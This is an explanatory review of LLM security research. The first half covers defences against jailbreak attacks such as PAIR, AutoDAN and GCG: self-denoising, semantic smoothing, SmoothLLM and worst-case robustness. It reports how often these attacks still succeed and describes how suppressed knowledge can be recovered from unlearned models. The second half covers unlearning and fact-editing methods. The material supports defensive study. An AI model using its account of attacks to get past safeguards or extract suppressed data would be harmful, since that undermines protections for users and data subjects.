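Ji and colleagues tested jailbreak defences on Vicuna-1.5-13B, an LLM trained to refuse harmful requests, using 50 such requests. With self-denoising, the model answers ten repaired copies of each prompt, another LLM judges whether each answer is harmful, and the method returns one of the answers from the majority side. In the hardest test, an attacking LLM kept rewriting its prompts in response to the defended model. The undefended model refused 28% of the requests. At their best settings, the defences raised this to 56% for SmoothLLM, which alters random characters, 66% for random masking and 68% for self-denoising, which is one request more than random masking.

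Part of self-denoising's advantage comes from the scoring. Noisy copies sometimes led the model to reply that it did not understand, and the researchers counted this as a failed defence. That is reasonable, since a model that can't understand its input is not much use, but such a reply gives the attacker nothing harmful. With 30% of words masked, random masking led to a refusal in 66% of cases and confusion in another 8%, so it prevented a harmful answer in 74%. Self-denoising led to a refusal in 68% and never caused confusion, so in this test it helped more by keeping the prompt readable than by blocking attacks.

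### Rewriting the prompt instead of masking it

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) replaces masking with rewriting the prompt in ways meant to preserve its meaning. Alexander Robey, who had developed SmoothLLM, shared first authorship with two of Chang's students, and Chang was again last author. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The LLM itself rewrites the prompt and answers each version, and a vote among the answers determines whether it refuses.

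The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling can break up a string of nonsense characters added by an attacker, but it doesn't remove a fluent story designed to make a harmful request seem acceptable. A summary can remove the story, but also details that an ordinary user wanted. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose the type of rewrite for each prompt. They rewarded it when the LLM refused a jailbreak or answered an ordinary request correctly, and it learned to favour summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks and lighter changes for ordinary prompts.

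The next table shows results for Vicuna-13B when the attacks targeted the defended model directly. The first two columns give the percentage of 50 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The last two are scores on ordinary requests, where higher is better.

| Defence | PAIR attack | AutoDAN attack | Following instructions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 90 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
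| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 48 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| EraseAndCheck | 28 | 60 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| Summaries only | 38 | 46 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Rewrites chosen at random | 58 | 68 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Rewrites chosen by the network | 34 | 42 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

EraseAndCheck, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, did better against PAIR but much worse on ordinary requests. The learned choice kept most of Vicuna's usefulness. It also did well on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval, which were not in the network's training data, so it had not just memorized the kinds of prompt in the test. LLaMA-2-7B lost more of its usefulness, and its score for following instructions dropped from 44.7 to 31.1. A third to two fifths of the attacks on Vicuna still succeeded.

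The rewrites also helped explain one attack, GCG, which adds nonsense-looking strings to a harmful request. When Vicuna paraphrased these prompts, the strings often became readable instructions about the form or tone of the answer. To check that Vicuna had not invented these instructions, the researchers showed people two of the paraphrases and an answer to one of the original prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

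Semantic smoothing has no guarantee comparable to the one for masking. The proof for masking relies on copies that hide every altered word and are therefore identical before and after the attack. In semantic smoothing, an LLM produces each copy from the whole prompt, so one altered word can affect every copy.

### Costs and later evidence

All of these defences multiply the computation needed to use a model. Lee and colleagues drew 100,000 samples for each image. Self-denoising used 500 copies to certify a text. Each copy may need one call to fill the gaps and another to classify the result, so one label can take up to 1,000 calls. Using fewer copies also weakens the guarantee. Being 95% confident that a label's true share exceeds 60% requires an observed share of about 64% in 500 copies, but only 60.3% in 100,000. Semantic smoothing needs about three calls per copy, to rewrite the prompt,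 answer it and judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues name running time as their method's main limitation.

The models, Alpaca, Vicuna, LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, are also old and far weaker than the LLMs of 2026, which may be better at repairing a sentence but may also face better attacks. Random masking has continued to spread. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank texts, where an attacker might alter a document to raise its ranking.

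Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied how well such defences hold up against the strongest possible attacker. They first attacked defended models, using full access to the models' internals. Defences with no random element, such as extra safety instructions, blocked almost no attacks. Randomized defences, including masking and SmoothLLM, held in 62% to 88% of cases, but the researchers do not take this as evidence of safety. The attacker could add 20 tokens, enough for a plain instruction that changes the model's answer, so successful attacks should exist. The researchers think the randomness mainly kept the search from finding them.

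They then calculated guarantees, using an argument much like the one from 2019. The task was to detect harmful requests, which is narrower than making an LLM's answers safe. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. This is small, but they put the maximum possible average at 2.12, because changing a word or two can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. They altered only 10% of tokens in each copy, far less than the majority-vote calculation requires. At that rate, random masking hides two given tokens together in only 1% of copies, so the guarantee can cover two changes only if the detector raises an alarm when fewer than 1% of copies look harmful.

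The main experiments cover random masking, random replacement of tokens and SmoothLLM, but not self-denoising or semantic smoothing. The finding about randomness is also relevant to those two methods, because their jailbreak results also come from attacks that had to search against a randomized model. The success rates of those attacks are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

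## Removing and correcting what a language model knows

Some of what a language model learns may be wrong, outdated or private, and defences against altered inputs don't change what it has learned. In November 2024, UC Santa Barbara announced that Chang had won a five-year CAREER award of nearly $600,000 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to work on this problem. The award is for researchers early in their careers, and Chang had applied once before without success.

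Chang wants to build what he calls a "wiki" model, an LLM that many people could correct the way they edit Wikipedia. Most LLMs come from large companies, and he said their size and training make it hard for a community to fix them piece by piece. His plan starts with finding where a model stores a fact and how it uses that fact to produce an answer. The next step is "surgical" editing, or correcting one fact without disturbing the others. He expects the same understanding to make it easier to add knowledge for a particular task.

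Chang said the LLMs of the time were good enough to correct grammar or help him answer students' emails, but that many questions had to be settled before anyone used them where the stakes were higher. He appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic risk from AI or about regulation.

### Subtracting a second model

Unlearning usually starts with a forget set, which contains text the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents everything it should keep. The standard approach trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS paper whose authors include Sijia Liu and Yang Zhang, describes two faults in this approach. First, the loss on the forget set grows without bound as the probability of the correct word approaches zero, so training can keep raising it until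 the model produces nonsense. Second, a small retain set can't represent everything an LLM knows.

In their example, the forget set is about Isaac Newton, the retain set covers Aristotle, and neither mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After five rounds of standard training, the model no longer gave Newton's birthplace and still gave Aristotle's, but it had also lost Hinton's. After ten rounds, its answers about all three broke down into the word "Christmas" over and over. (Newton was born on Christmas Day.)

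Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. The assistant learns to predict the forget set well and to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the retain set. Both goals have a limit, so training doesn't diverge. The assistant also doesn't need training examples of everything the main model should retain, because it never learned most of that knowledge.

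When the combined system writes, it subtracts the assistant's logits, multiplied by a weight, from the main model's. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before the scores become probabilities. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the first is the fact to forget:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's logits | 5 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
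| Assistant's logits | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Main minus 0.8 × assistant | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 29% |

On other subjects, the assistant's logits should all be equal. Subtracting the same number from each of the main model's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so its answer stays the same.

The researchers built the assistant from the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers and trained only a small set of added weights. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the resulting model with one never trained on those authors. A value near 0 means the two are easy to tell apart, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a success. Utility measures how much knowledge the model retains about other authors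 and the real world.

| Method | Forget quality: 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Utility: 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| ULD | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent is the standard approach, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version of it. Both rows use a retain set. ULD kept its full utility and took less than a third of NPO's training time. The gain in forget quality is harder to interpret, because a higher p-value only means weaker evidence of a difference. The two-author task has only 40 questions, and even gradient ascent passes it.

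ULD also does some damage that the unchanged utility score doesn't show. When ULD made the model forget 20 authors, ROUGE-L, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer, fell from 98.2 to 85.9 for questions about the retained authors. NPO scored far lower, at 41.1.

Ji and colleagues' results show that ULD also depends on extra training data, although they write that reversing the goals is enough to cure the two faults. They gave the assistant paraphrases of the forget set and added false versions of its facts to the retain set so that the assistant would learn only the true ones. Without either addition, forget quality on 20 authors was 0.0000001 and utility was 0.53. The extra data did not help the standard methods, and it lowered the utility of one NPO variant from 0.32 to 0.08, so ULD's advantage comes from combining the reversed goals with the extra data.

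They also tried ULD on a model that they had trained on passages from the Harry Potter books. When the model continued those passages, its score on BLEU, another measure of overlap, fell from 8.02 to 0.67, slightly below its score before that training. Its average accuracy on six general benchmarks changed little, from 66.93% to 66.85%. This is good evidence that ULD can stop a model from copying text, though the model may still be able to describe a novel's plot. ULD also requires extra computation whenever anyone uses the main model, because the assistant has to run alongside it.

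### Giving a person someone else's facts

Text about a person also contains facts about other things, which a model should keep when it forgets the person. Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, was born in Rantzau, a town in Holstein. A model that forgets Wattenbach should lose his birthplace but still know where Rantzau is. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich proposed a method called Who's Harry Potter, which replaces a name in the text with a generic one and trains the model to continue as if the text were about the other person. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, EMNLP 2024), which Jaakkola co-authored, explained why this method works and improved it.

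Their explanation treats the facts about Wattenbach as a common cause. The facts affect both the beginning of a sentence about him, such as the year it mentions, and the way it ends. To remove their influence, one holds the beginning fixed and averages over all the facts that could have been true of him:

P(next word | do(text)) = Σ P(next word | text, facts) × P(facts)

Here "do" means that someone sets the text by intervention, so that it carries no information about the facts. A model has learned only Wattenbach's real facts, so the method borrows other people's:

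1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another person's, such as Alan Turing's.
2. Tell the model to use its knowledge of Turing, and record the probability it gives each next word.
3. Move any probability on Turing's name back to Wattenbach's, so that the text doesn't suddenly change subject.
4. Repeat with other names, 20 in the main experiments, and average the probabilities.
5. Train the model to give these averages when it reads the original text.

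Without the averaging, a single substitute would teach the model a false fact. If the model assigns 80% probability to Turing's birthplace, it would learn to assign 80% to the same town as Wattenbach's birthplace. Averaging over 20 people born in different towns gives each town only 4%. In the experiments, models trained on such flat averages tended to output some form of "I don't know."

The derivation assumes that the preceding text leads to the next word and not the other way round. This assumption fits most sentences in a biography, but not one that begins "Germany is the birth country of", where the person's name determines the words before it. The derivation also treats facts about everyone else as fixed.

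Liu and colleagues built a test set around 100 people with Wikipedia pages. It has 476 questions about them, 1,826 about other things mentioned on their pages and 493 about unrelated famous people. They left celebrities and former US presidents out of the 100 because knowledge about such people is connected to too much other knowledge to remove without damaging the model. That is sensible for an experiment, but famous people may also ask for a model to forget them.

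A successful method had to meet five criteria: the model should reveal nothing correct about the person, still answer unrelated questions, write sensible replies, state that information is unavailable instead of inventing facts, and withstand jailbreaks. The new method did well on all five, and the model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by stating that the information was unavailable. Gradient ascent often produced gibberish. Telling the model not to discuss the people made it refuse unrelated questions as well, and jailbreaks could get around the instruction. GPT-4 wrote the questions and graded many of the replies, but grading by Llama 3 gave consistent results.

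On TOFU, using one substitute name gave results closer to those of the model trained without data on the authors than averaging over several names did. That model gives confident answers about the authors, whereas averaging leads to admissions of ignorance. A method therefore can't fully imitate retraining and also meet the criterion against inventing facts.

### Removal or suppression

ULD doesn't remove anything from the main model. In the three-token example, anyone who has the model's weights can switch off the assistant and raise the first token's probability from 29% back to 91%. Ji and colleagues present the unchanged weights as an advantage because nothing can damage the model's other knowledge, but leaving the weights unchanged is a drawback when someone asks for personal data to be deleted. Yuan, Pang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language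 Models* (2024) that methods which change the weights are closer to what the legal right to be forgotten requires.

Charu Aggarwal, who served on Chang's thesis committee, co-wrote *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review that divides methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim only to suppress it. It classes logit subtraction, which ULD uses, as suppression. According to the review, data protection law may require removal, but suppression may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. ULD could therefore suit a company that runs its own model and wants to stop it from reciting a novel, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

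Suppressing an answer too strongly can reveal it. In the example, a weight of 0.75 would make all three tokens equally likely, as they might be in a model that had never learned the fact. A weight of 1.5 would reduce the first token's probability to 2%, and someone who asked the question repeatedly could work out the secret by noticing which answer rarely appears.

Two later methods also adjust logits. *UCD* (2025) reports the best balance of forgetting and utility on TOFU among the methods it compares, which don't include ULD. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) shifts the main model's logits by the difference between two small models' logits. This should help when an assistant isn't perfectly flat. Suppose a small model that has learned the fact gives (4, 1, 0) and one that hasn't gives (1, 1, 0). Their shared preference for the second token over the third cancels, and adding the difference of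 (−3, 0, 0) turns the main model's (5, 2, 2) into (2, 2, 2). Subtracting 0.75 times the first small model's logits alone would give (2, 1.25, 2), which wrongly lowers the second token.

The name-changing method alters the model's weights, but that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) cites evidence that "forgotten" knowledge can return after a little further training, even on unrelated data, or after compressing the model's weights to lower precision. Liu and colleagues' method is best described as suppressing knowledge well enough to withstand the two jailbreaks they tried. They say that it has no theoretical guarantee and that their conclusions apply only to those jailbreaks. The knowledge they targeted also came from the model's original training, and *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), an audit of existing methods, singles out removing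 such knowledge as a challenge that needs more research.

The benchmarks are a problem too. Yuan and colleagues examined a TOFU model that had never seen the forgotten authors, which is the standard other methods try to match. GPT-4o judged that 74% of the model's answers to questions about them were invented. A model could therefore get a perfect forget-quality score while making things up about people who asked to be forgotten. In the Newton example, ULD similarly ended up replying that Newton was a fictional character. Yuan and colleagues also criticize word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, because a model can name the right city, repeat "work" many times and still get full marks.

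Matching a retrained model's answers on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence that a model has lost the information. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as matching the weights that retraining would produce, and they note that a model's refusal to answer doesn't show that the information is gone. They want tests of whether it comes back after attacks and later updates. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. By that definition, making a model forget Wattenbach is a different task and needs a different name.

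### Adding knowledge without teaching a model to invent

Chang's plan for a wiki model also requires ways to add correct knowledge, but ordinary training can make a model less truthful. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024), an ICLR 2025 paper co-authored by Chang and Zhang, gives the example of training a model to answer that John Estes was born in 1987. If Estes didn't appear in the model's earlier training, it can't connect the answer to existing knowledge. It may instead learn to name a plausible year when asked about someone unfamiliar.

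Their method, Prereq-Tune, separates facts from skills. It first trains a small set of added weights, the knowledge module, on the facts that the training examples will need. It then freezes that module and trains a second one, the skill module, to do the task, such as writing biographies. Because the facts are already available, this training does not encourage guessing. Afterwards the researchers discard the knowledge module, and the skill module has to rely on the knowledge in the original model.

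A stronger version uses invented people. For a fictitious Avery Linwood, one knowledge module might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace. The skill module trains with each in turn and gets the same request for a biography, but the correct answer includes only the fact in the current knowledge module. The skill module therefore has to learn to write only what the model knows. Real people wouldn't work because the original model might already know the missing fact.

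The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of factual claims in biographies and medical summaries that Wikipedia supported, and the percentage of short questions that the model answered correctly.

| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.70 | 69.94 | 46.42 |
| Ordinary, familiar facts only | 41.16 | 65.92 | 45.31 |
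| Invented people or facts, no knowledge module | 15.44 | 64.44 | 44.98 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.30 | 74.35 | 47.91 |

The third row shows that the knowledge module is essential, since invented data alone did serious harm. The gain on biographies is large, although more than half of the claims were still wrong. Part of the gain comes from making fewer claims, an average of 16.0 per biography compared with 20.8 after ordinary training. Biographies from both methods contain roughly seven correct claims, but the number of false ones drops from about 14 to 9. In a separate test that varied the length of the biographies, Prereq-Tune was the most accurate at every length. On short questions, the gain over ordinary training was only 1.5 points.

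In another experiment, closer to the idea of an editable model, the researchers trained two new knowledge modules with conflicting facts about invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either module in place, the model gave that module's answer about 95% of the time. With neither, it did about as well as a model that had never seen any invented data. The skill module had also picked up almost nothing from its own training examples. By itself, it answered 4% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% for a model trained on them directly.

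Taking out a knowledge module therefore removes its facts in a way that neither unlearning method can guarantee, because those facts were never mixed into the main model. This only works for knowledge stored separately from the start, so it can't correct what an LLM learned in its original training. These experiments also used one module at a time, whereas a model with many editors would have to combine many.
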